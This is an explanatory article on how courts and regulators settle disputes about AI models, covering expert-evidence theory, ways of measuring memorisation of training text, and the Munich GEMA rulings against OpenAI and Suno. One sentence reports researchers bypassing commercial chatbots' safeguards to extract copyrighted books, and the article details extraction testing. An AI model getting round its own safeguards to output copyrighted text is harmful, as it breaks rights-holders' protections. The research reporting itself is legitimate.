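# How courts, regulators and standards bodies settle technical disputes about what AI models contain

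## How someone without technical training can decide between experts

Courts, data protection authorities and standards bodies now have to settle factual disputes about artificial intelligence models, such as whether a model holds copies of the works it was trained on, which tasks it can complete, and what it represents internally. These adjudicators are mostly lawyers and officials with no training in machine learning. They depend on experts, who often disagree and are often paid by one of the sides. Legal systems had procedures for this situation long before language models existed. Some procedures let each party hire its own expert, some have the court choose one, and some require a party to announce an experiment before running it. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how well such procedures work.

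In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether an AI model contains copies of works it was trained on. In London on 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a picture agency's claim against the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The dispute centred on the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. Smith held that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that memorisation of song lyrics inside a language model is itself an act of reproduction, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. Neither ruling was final when it came out. The second only partly contradicts the first, although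 The Decoder called it a direct contradiction in *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Understanding why takes some knowledge of what weights are.

### What training leaves behind

To train a language model, a developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's weights start out as random numbers. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have made that token more probable, and shifts the weights a little in that direction. It repeats this for one stretch of text after another, an enormous number of times. For an image generator, the program adds noise to pictures, the model estimates the noise,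 and the program corrects the weights in a similar way. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion as a model that samples new images from probability distributions learned from the training data.

Each correction during training shifts a great many weights, and each output depends on a great many of them, so no weight belongs to any one text. A person who opens the file finds only a long run of decimals and can't point to where a given song is stored. A song the model can reproduce is in the file only in the sense that the model, given the right opening words, assigns a very high probability to each following word. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes token probabilities "often close to 100%" for memorised content. The probabilities multiply, so if every token of a 200-token lyric has a probability of 99%, the model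 will print the whole lyric in about 13% of attempts. At 50% per token, the chance is less than one in 10<sup>60</sup>.

*Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes one of the London experts, who argued that the weights could not possibly store all the training images because the training dataset took up around 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes. The arithmetic is sound (the ratio is about 64,000 to one), but it shows only that the weights cannot store every image. At 100 kilobytes a picture, 3.44 gigabytes would have room for some 34,000 pictures if the weights held nothing else, and nine song lyrics need only a few thousand bytes each. When an expert says that a model cannot contain its training data, the adjudicator therefore has to ask whether the expert means all of the data or any of it.

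### What exactly is in dispute

A memorisation claim is that someone can reconstruct, from the model itself, a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a training item. The usual proof is extraction, deliberately getting the model to output the item. Regurgitation is the broader term for any such output, whether or not the user wanted it. A capability claim is about which tasks a model can complete, and the answer depends heavily on elicitation, the prompts, tools and effort testers use to bring out its abilities. An internal-representation claim is about the information, concepts or goals encoded inside the model beyond what its outputs show. This kind is the hardest to settle because two models could give identical answers to every test question and still differ inside.

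Claims about outputs also come in two strengths. An existence claim is that a model can produce some output at least once under some conditions. One success proves it, but no number of failures refutes it, since the next prompt might work. A frequency claim is about how often the output appears under stated conditions, so proving it requires a sample and a denominator. In the London judgment, the court found limited trade mark infringement because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures bearing Getty's watermark. The evidence proved that such pictures existed but, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decision in Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) reports, it gave the court no basis for finding how many users had generated in real life.

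Failed attempts to produce an output give some information about how often it occurs. If testers run *n* independent prompts, drawn from the kind of use that matters, and never see the output, they can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 3,000 prompts, that limit is about one in a thousand. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still produce the output up to a million times daily, and the limit doesn't apply to prompts of a different kind from those in the sample.

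### Hand's question and Brewer's coin

Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, argued in 1901 that jurors need experts because they can't judge a technical matter themselves, yet when two experts contradict each other, the law asks those same jurors to decide between them. The US Supreme Court had already remarked in 1858 that litigants could obtain opposite expert opinions "in any amount" (quoted in Haack, 2003, *Trials & tribulations*). In 1911 Hand, by then a judge, was still complaining that courts blundered along without impartial scientific help (quoted in Dillon, 2018, *Expertise on Trial*).

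The most pessimistic answer comes from the legal philosopher Scott Brewer, who concluded in 1998 that a non-expert choosing between sincere experts with similar credentials will on average do no better than by tossing a coin. By Dillon's account, Brewer considered four ways a layperson might choose. The first is to second-guess the science directly, which is hopeless. The second is to look for plain failures of reasoning, such as self-contradiction, but an outsider can see few of the errors in, say, a complex statistical argument. The third is to go by demeanour, which has no particular connection to whether the witness has good grounds. The fourth is to compare credentials. This leads to a regress, because the certifiers need certifying too. A more serious problem is that opposing experts often have credentials of about the same weight.

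Brewer objects to how courts reach their verdicts as well as to how often they are wrong. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdict even when it was right. Brewer says such a decision lacks "intellectual due process". His remedy was a judge with both legal authority and scientific competence.

A survey of judges gives some support to pessimism about whether people without technical training can decide between experts. US federal courts screen experts before they testify because of an old fear that non-experts give expert testimony too much weight (Saks 2023). Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, judges may consider whether a method is falsifiable, its error rate, peer review and general acceptance in the field. Dillon reports a survey of 400 state judges in which 91% called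 error rate a useful guide, but only 4% gave answers that clearly showed they understood it. Only one of the judges asked the interviewer what "error rate" meant. For falsifiability, the figures were 88% and 6%.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was slightly more hopeful. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could be justified in trusting one expert over another without becoming an expert, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records. Some of these are much more reliable than others when most of the people who understand a model work for its developer or are funded by it.

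A novice can first look at the experts' arguments. Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, so a novice cannot check whether it is true, but the novice can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert answers every point and the other does not, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that a polished, quick speaker can give the same impression. In disputes about AI models, unequal access can also mislead the novice. An expert with the weights, the training data and the logs can rebut almost anything said by an expert who has only the public chatbot, and the novice may mistake this difference in access for a difference in expertise.

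Counting heads fares worse, and Goldman shows why with a little probability. Let *H* be the disputed hypothesis. The force of one expert's assertion of *H* is a ratio: how probable the assertion is if *H* is true, divided by how probable it is if *H* is false. Say 0.8 against 0.2, which gives 4. A second expert who agrees multiplies this by a ratio of the same form, except that both probabilities now take the first expert's view as given:

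P(second asserts *H* | first asserts *H*, *H* true) ÷ P(second asserts *H* | first asserts *H*, *H* false)

If the second expert worked independently and is equally good, the factor is again 4 and the total is 16. If the second would have agreed with the first whether or not *H* was true, the factor is 1 and the total stays at 4, even with ten more experts like that. Experts who don't defer to each other can still add nothing if they share a source of error. For example, engineers who all tested a model on one set of prompts that the company supplied will all miss whatever those prompts don't reveal. The adjudicator therefore needs to know whether each additional expert would have noticed if the first had been wrong.

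Credentials and third-party ratings also have this weakness, because they are a form of agreement in which established members of a field certify those who share its methods. Asking what "the field" accepts, as American courts did for most of the twentieth century, does not help much either. Dillon describes how the argument then becomes about who belongs to the field. A narrow definition tends to favour the side offering the contested method, and a field limited to a few laboratories' own staff would be very narrow.

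To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund studies of the drugs that look best. Still, a novice who knows that only one of two experts has a stake in the answer has good reason to prefer the other. If both have a stake, the novice has reason to discount both, but not to choose one over the other. Goldman thinks bias across a whole discipline is even more serious, because outsiders have such trouble seeing it.

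Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone alive today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, for example, but anyone outside there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can therefore check some claims later that only experts could assess when they were made. Someone who repeatedly gets such claims right must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. Who funds the expert matters little here, as long as someone else chooses the questions and scores the answers. But Goldman concedes that jurors can't go out and collect witnesses' track records.

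### From listening to testing

Later writers have looked for alternatives to Brewer's coin toss. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* examines several proposals. Dillon proposes an office of scientific adjuncts within the federal judiciary, who would decide technical questions before trial and testify at trial. He reasons that no judge can be an expert in every science, but a court could employ people who together cover the common ones. Someone would still have to choose the adjuncts, and in machine learning many of the candidates would have worked for a party or hope to.

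The better reply, at least for disputes about models, builds on the eclipse example. Brewer's novice only listens to the experts, but an adjudicator can also order a test, and a model, unlike a car crash or a tumour, usually stays unchanged until it can be tested. Suppose two experts disagree about whether a model has memorised a song. The adjudicator can have each of them write down what the model will print when given the song's first line with web search switched off, and then have someone run the test in front of both. Anyone who can read can check the predictions against the output. Some expert questions remain, such as whether the prompt gave the answer away or whether the prompts were a fair selection, but they are narrower and easier to argue about in plain language.

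Checking experts against later events that everyone can see works best for claims that a model can produce a particular output. It also works for claims about how often a model does so, if the parties can agree on a sample. For claims about what a model represents internally, there is often no later event that would show everyone who was right. The nearest substitute is a known-answer test, which tries a method or an expert on cases whose answer the organiser already knows. For example, the organiser might train a model on planted material and ask the expert to find it without knowing what was planted. Success is evidence that the method works, but it applies to a commercial model only to the extent that the two models are alike.

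### Facts, law and who must prove what

Courts decide questions of fact, about what is the case, and questions of law, about what follows from those facts under the rules. Whether someone can get a given lyric out of a given model is a question of fact, but whether a lyric that exists only as probabilities spread over many parameters counts as a "reproduction" is a question of law. The Munich court decided that it does. CMS reports that the court treated the form of storage as irrelevant so long as the model could render the lyrics recognisably. Smith was applying a British statute with a different term, "infringing copy", to a different kind of model trained on different works. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not contend that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have involved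 infringement. Both courts could therefore be right on their facts. They disagree less than the headlines suggested, and a good part of their disagreement is legal.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not established. In civil cases it normally lies on the claimant, so a claimant can lose because the evidence was thin, which does not show that the fact is false. Smith went further and stated that the model stores none of the works. That point was barely contested, which matters to anyone citing the case for what image models contain.

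How much proof is enough depends on the standard of proof. English civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not. American courts speak of a "preponderance" of the evidence, which the appeal court in *Larson v. Jo Ann Cab Corp* glossed as a long latinism for "weigh more", while doubting that most jurors clearly understood it. German civil judges must be convinced that the fact is true, to a degree that leaves no reasonable doubt in practice, which is nominally a stricter test. Behind any standard there is a judgement about which mistake is worse. If *p* is the probability that a claim is true, acting on it makes sense when

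*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a dangerous capability would be as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the model has the capability, which is the ordinary civil standard. If missing it would be nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%. A body that follows civil court procedures can use a different threshold from the courts.

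Procedure also determines who investigates the facts. In adversarial systems, such as those of England and the United States, the parties gather the evidence, hire experts and cross-examine the other side's, while the judge mostly listens. In inquisitorial systems, the judge directs the inquiry and normally picks the expert. German civil procedure lies between the two, since the parties must put forward the facts but the court appoints an expert if it decides it needs one. The Munich court decided the GEMA case without appointing one.

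### When to trust a finding

The right answer is usually unknown, so we can seldom check directly whether a finding is correct. The later sections instead apply five tests to each procedure.

1. Accuracy where the truth is known. The procedure, or the expert, gets the right answer on cases whose answer the organiser already has.
2. Reproducibility by the other side. The opposing party, given the same model version, prompts and settings, gets the same result. Opponents have every reason to look for the flaw, so a result they can repeat counts for more than one that a colleague has repeated.
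3. Agreement between independent deciders. Separate adjudicators or experts reach the same answer. "Independent" has Goldman's meaning here: each would have had a real chance of noticing the others' mistake.
4. A stated scope and error rate. The finding names the model version, the conditions and the kind of claim, and gives some figure for how often the method goes wrong, in words that a judge can use.
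5. Survival of later evidence. The finding still stands after better tools, fuller access or an appeal on the facts. A reversal on a point of law does not count against it.

A finding can pass some of these tests and fail others. Extracting one lyric from one model may be reproducible but come with no error rate, and two courts may agree because both relied on the same expert report. The fifth test also takes years. By then the developer will probably have withdrawn the model, and retesting it may be impossible unless someone has kept a copy of the weights.

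## What it means to say a model has memorised a text, and how it is measured

Parties, courts and scholars in disputes over language models have used "memorise" in different senses. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) offers lawyers a definition to clear this up. Under it, a model has memorised a text if someone can extract from the model itself an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that particular text, which must be in the training data. Summarising a novel does not meet this definition because a summary is not a near-exact copy, and reproducing a stock phrase from the novel does not meet it because the phrase is too small a part of the whole.

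When researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into Stable Diffusion, it returned a grainier, slightly shifted version of a photograph from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann count that photograph as memorised. They don't count the pictures ChatGPT produced when a user asked for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, because no picture of that scene existed for the model to copy. Those pictures still showed a recognisable Vader and may raise copyright problems of their own.

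Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the weights. Extraction and regurgitation happen later, when someone prompts the model, and are evidence of memorisation rather than its cause. Cooper and Grimmelmann use a wider term, reconstruction, for getting the copy out by any means, with or without a prompt. A developer can therefore put a filter in front of a chatbot to stop it printing a song, but the song remains in the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which permanently withholds one page in ten from searchers although its database holds scans of the whole books.

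When a model reproduces a text, a tester can measure how much of it came from the prompt and how much from the weights. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that the text is in the model at all. He wrote that if you measured a toothpick finely enough and converted its length into binary and then into English, you could find the day's lead article from the *New York Times* in it. But the instructions for reading the toothpick would have to contain the whole article. A prompt can also contain the text, so when a model repeats a paragraph that the user has just pasted in, the output is no evidence about its training. A prompt of a few words, however, can't contain a novel.

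### From probabilities to tries

The standard test uses a passage, usually 100 tokens long, that the tester knows or suspects was in the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and records the probability that the model assigns to the passage's next token. The tester then adds that token to the prompt and repeats the step until the end of the passage. Multiplying the 50 probabilities gives *p*, the chance that the model will continue the passage word for word in a single try.

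This test doesn't require generating any text, because running the passage through the model once gives all 50 token probabilities. But the tester needs the model's weights, or at least access to those probabilities. With a closed chatbot, an outsider can only send the same prompt many times and count how often the output matches the passage.

If one try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one match is therefore

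1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each try has a chance *p* of producing a match, a tester needs log(1 − *c*) ÷ log(1 − *p*) tries, rounded up, to have a chance *c* of at least one match. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits the definition of extraction based on this formula to Jamie Hayes and colleagues.

If the model gives each token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.9, then *p* is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%, and it takes about 580 tries to have a 95% chance of at least one match. At 0.99 per token, *p* is about 60% and four tries are enough. At 0.5 per token, it would take more than three million billion tries.

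Extraction is evidence of memorisation because *p* falls steeply when the model has not memorised the passage. A capable model can predict much of ordinary prose, but most passages contain a few words that are hard to predict from context, and each can cut *p* by a factor of ten or a hundred. Over 50 tokens, *p* stays high only if the model also assigns those words a high probability.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

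*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers used for training. The team drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors who had sued Meta.

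For each book, the team tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters, from beginning to end. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 passages. The model could choose each token only from the 40 most probable. The team counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. They then calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie inside at least one continuation with *p* above a chosen value.

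Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table gives coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
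| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't show whether a model memorised it. Models of similar size from different developers also differed in how much they memorised. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, but under 6% for comparable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

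An average across many books can hide the near-complete memorisation of one. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but practically the whole of Orwell's *1984*. *Persistence of memorization* (2025), a post on the copyright blog TechnoLlama, cites the study as confirming that memorisation of books is extremely rare, and argues for keeping the subject out of legal argument. Memorisation is rare across a large collection, but a copyright claim is about a particular book, so the average is irrelevant to the owner of *1984*.

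The tester supplies 50 tokens of the real text each time, so high coverage doesn't mean that anyone can extract a whole book in one piece. The team tested whole-book extraction separately, with Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*. They started the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly fed its own output back in as the next prompt. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a score of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they helped it by adding the next chapter heading. The method for choosing tokens involved no randomness, so an opposing expert with the same model and code should get the same text.

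In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) report trying a similar procedure on *Sandman Slim*. The model wrote fluent pages that did not follow the book, but it named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. Training had evidently left some information about the novel in the weights, but this procedure found no copy of the novel.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems from 2025. Two of them continued copyrighted books on request and produced large amounts of text. The other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and some attempts failed altogether. When an attempt fails, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the text or the software around it blocked the answer.

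An adjudicator should not treat these papers as independent evidence. Cooper is an author of the definition, the books study, the study of commercial systems and the legal article, and Lemley, who has represented AI developers in court, co-wrote two of them. In Goldman's terms, a second paper from the same people adds less support than an independent one would. A better reason to trust the results on open-weight models is that the weights are public, so anyone who doubts the results can rerun the test.

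### A model too small to hold its data

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model can store more carefully than the London expert's comparison of file sizes did. The researchers trained small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a string better than chance only by storing something about it. A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The researchers measured how many of those bits the trained model supplied, added them up over all the strings, and enlarged the dataset until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight.

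Apply that to a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, and the capacity comes to about 0.002 bits per token. The model plainly can't hold all its data. But this is a limit on a sum. If *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of bits stored about item *i*, and *C* is the capacity, then

*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>*N*</sub> ≤ *C*

Morris and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind, under which almost every term can be close to zero while a few are as large as the works themselves. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits uncompressed. At 3.6 bits per weight, it would use the capacity of about 600,000 weights, less than a hundred-thousandth of a model with 70 billion. One per cent of that model's capacity would hold more than a thousand novels that long.

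A model's capacity is not divided evenly among the texts it is trained on. Each time a passage recurs in the data, the training program adjusts the weights again to predict it better, and researchers have found that repetition makes memorisation more likely. A popular song or a much-quoted novel can therefore take up far more than the average share of capacity.

The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain. It comes from models of at most 20 million weights, and Lemley and Cooper warn against reading it as a fact about commercial models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same kind of test on another family of models and got about 0.8 bits, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits. The uncertainty hardly affects the argument, because even at 0.8 bits, one per cent of the larger model's capacity would hold some 250 novels.

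A developer's expert could find better support elsewhere in Morris and colleagues' work. When they trained models on a large set of real text with duplicates removed, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen. In that setting, every successful "extraction" was a good guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) that near-duplicates can make supposedly unseen text familiar to a model. Even if the result stands, it applies to text that occurs once in a large collection, so it doesn't cover famous lyrics, which occur many times.

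### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether an item was in the training data. In its simplest form, the tester measures how well the model predicts the item and answers "yes" if the prediction is better than some cut-off. In a copyright case, the answer bears on whether the developer copied the work to train the model. Whether the finished model holds a copy is a separate question, and either answer can be yes when the other is no.

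In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though the testers could not extract any passages. In the books study, by contrast, Phi 4 could complete a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although its developer did not train it on whole in-copyright books. In those passages Coates quotes the King James Bible, a speech by Barack Obama and other well-known texts, which probably also appeared elsewhere in the model's training data. Extracting a famous quotation is therefore poor evidence that the developer used a particular book containing it.

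Membership inference also works badly on large models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods, which trains many extra models for comparison. The method did better than guessing, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, meaning that if it were given one text from the training data and one from outside it, it would rank the training text higher less than 70% of the time.

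For a court, the error rate of membership inference tests is a bigger obstacle than their modest accuracy. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such a test proves nothing unless its user knows how often it gives a positive result for a model that never saw the text. Measuring that rate would require retraining a huge model without the text, or knowing exactly what was in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already shown how an opponent could exploit this in front of a judge or jury by running the test on items that resemble the disputed one but were never in the data, and showing how often it flags them.

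Zhang and colleagues accept three alternatives. An owner can plant unique strings (canaries) in a document before publishing it, mark the text with a hidden statistical pattern, or rely on extraction.

### Why two honest experts report different numbers

Two experts may accept the same definitions, test the same weights and calculate correctly, yet still get results that differ by a factor of five or ten. The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time. OLMo 2 32B is useful for these comparisons because its training data is public.

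| Choice | Model and text | One setting | Another setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of match | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 10 tokens: 7.54% of passages | 50 tokens: 0.74% | Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues |
| Control texts | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia, 10 tokens | none: 7.54% of passages | after subtracting the rate for unseen text: 5.70% | Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues |
| Near-match rule | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | exact only: 1.42% of passages | small differences allowed: 2.57% | Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) |
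| Length of prefix | Llama 3.1 70B, *Beloved* | 50 tokens: about 12.5% of the book | 800 tokens: nearly 80% | Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) |
| Number of tries | Llama 3.1 70B, *The Da Vinci Code* | up to 100,000: 12.3% of the book | no practical limit: 68.5% | Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues |

Tests that use short matches give high memorisation rates partly because a good model can guess ten tokens. To find out how often this happens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran the same test on Wikipedia entries written after the model's training had ended. Guessing could account for about a quarter of the ten-token successes. At 50 tokens, the success rate on unseen text was close to zero. An expert who reports short matches without such a control overstates how much the model has memorised, and readers can't tell this from the headline figure.

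A test that counts only exact matches can understate what a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1. An older form of the test checks only the continuation produced by taking the most probable token at each step. That continuation differs slightly from the book, so the passage fails the test. Yet the model has about a 14% chance of producing the exact text, or about 36% if two continuations with trivial differences also count. Even spelling can affect the result. The researchers' reference text of *Harry Potter* was the British edition, with "Mum", but Llama 3.1 70B had learned the American one, with "Mom". Cooper and Grimmelmann leave the rule for near matches open and require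 only that whoever picks one applies it consistently.

Suitable control texts are sometimes hard to find. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a novel by the same author published after the model was trained. Another control, a recent prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the training data, so they removed those passages. Sherlock Holmes can have no proper control, because Conan Doyle died long before any such model was trained. An expert must then use a looser comparison, such as other detective fiction, and the opposing expert may reasonably prefer a different one.

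Whether a passage can be extracted in practice also depends heavily on the number of tries. For each book, the highest *p* anywhere in the control novel's own prose set the threshold for memorisation. These thresholds ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>, so a passage could comfortably exceed one and still never appear in practice. At a thousand queries a second, a passage with *p* of 10<sup>−21</sup> would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that exceed the threshold and are almost certain to come out within a realistic number of tries.

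### How easily the text must come out

Whether Llama 3.1 70B "contains" 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* or 68% is thus partly a legal question. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that, under American copyright law, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will be more cautious and find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. American courts had not yet ruled on the point when they wrote.

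A model's weights are hard to classify as a copy of a text because they hold probabilities. American law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Earlier technologies fitted this definition well. A compressed photograph loses detail, but the file gives the same imperfect picture every time. A model may output a text on one try and something else on the next. If it takes thousands of tries, one can argue that the user made the copy by prompting. That is much harder to argue when a six-token prompt produces *Harry Potter*. The classification matters because if the weights are a copy, everyone who downloads them makes another one, even if nobody ever asks the model for the text.

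*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts rely too heavily on extraction research. According to Lemley and Cooper, the paper compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan carries some information about what the person saw, but a separate program has to build the image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, because the model under test writes the text itself. That is a good answer on the facts if the tester has used proper controls. Courts must still decide how much effort counts as straightforward, and an expert who allows one attempt will often reach a different conclusion from one who allows 100,000.

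## How the Munich court decided from outputs without an expert

In two cases brought by GEMA, the Munich Regional Court had to decide whether a model contained particular works. The first, in November 2025, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs in OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The second, in July 2026, concerned six compositions in the music generator of the American company Suno. In both cases, the judges inferred what the model contained from its outputs, without examining any weights or appointing a machine learning expert. The court held that a work can be in a model even if it is difficult to extract, so it did not have to decide how much effort would be too much.

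### Nine lyrics and a riddle

*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) sets out the Munich court's (LG München I) reasoning in the OpenAI case. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics of the nine songs were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the first and second verses. Without searching the web, the chatbot answered with altered but clearly recognisable versions of the lyrics.

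The court concluded that the lyrics in the outputs came from the model's weights, because the questions supplied little more than a title and the lyrics were too long and complex to have appeared by chance. For the general point that models can memorise training data, the judges relied on research papers that GEMA had filed, including Cooper and Grimmelmann's article.

OpenAI replied that a user can make a chatbot print almost anything, and offered a riddle as proof. It had 13 questions with one-word answers, which the chatbot had to join into a sentence. One asked for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, Manuel Neuer, to get the word "neuer", German for "new". Together the answers made four lines from two of the disputed songs. The court thought the example helped GEMA, and it was right. The riddle contains a clue to every word of the output, so the output reveals nothing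 about the weights, whereas GEMA's questions contained no such clues.

A better objection concerned the customised chatbots that GEMA's lawyers used for some of the tests. The chatbots' instructions described them as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. OpenAI said that these instructions and repeated testing of the prompts had provoked the outputs. The court replied that provocation was implausible with such simple prompts. The instructions may well have made the chatbots more likely to print lyrics, so the tests are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see them. But the instructions contained none of the lyrics, so the lyrics can't have come from them.

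OpenAI also pointed out that nearly all the outputs contained errors, which it called hallucinations. Errors don't explain the long passages that were correct, but the inference that the model contained the lyrics is weaker for "36 Grad" and "Männer". OpenAI said the chatbot had produced only fragments of those two songs. GEMA had filed further outputs for all nine songs, so the court was not relying on a single answer for each that might have been right by chance.

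The court could leave open how memorisation works because the form of storage did not matter to it. One could call the process storing or copying, or say, as OpenAI did, that the parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. The judges compared the result to an MP3 file, which discards sounds people can't hear, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information across the file.

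Token probabilities would have been more direct evidence. The judgment notes that OpenAI's programming interface can supply them and that researchers use them to detect memorisation, but the court cites none for the nine songs in its reasons. GEMA argued that the probabilities for memorised text are often close to 100%. Commentators have quoted this from the judgment, but it is not a finding of the court. The missing figures make little difference for long lyrics, which a model could not plausibly reproduce by guessing.

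### Six tunes and 338 prompts

The music case was harder. In LG München I (2026), the Suno judgment, GEMA claimed only the music of the six songs. Its staff and lawyers had typed in the original lyrics, a style such as "Disco, late 70s" and the title, so the words in the recordings were not evidence of what the model contained. The prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, so if a recording nevertheless had the original tune, that had to be explained. Suno admitted training on all six songs.

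Suno complained that GEMA had provoked the matches with thousands of elaborate prompts over several months. The court counted 3,779 prompts, of which only 338 concerned the six songs. The prompts for each song were identical, with 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four for "Mambo No. 5". The judges defined a steering prompt as one whose evaluative or suggestive instructions change the context and influence the result. Under this definition, repeating the same prompt in a fresh session is not steering, because the input, the weights and the probabilities all stay the same.

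Suno also argued that the lyrics had narrowed the choice of music, because their syllable count and stresses dictate the rhythm and the outline of the melody. The judges answered with their own reasoning about music theory. A stressed syllable usually falls on a stressed beat, but a composer can set the same words to entirely different notes, at any speed, in any key. The style labels were also too general to determine the melody.

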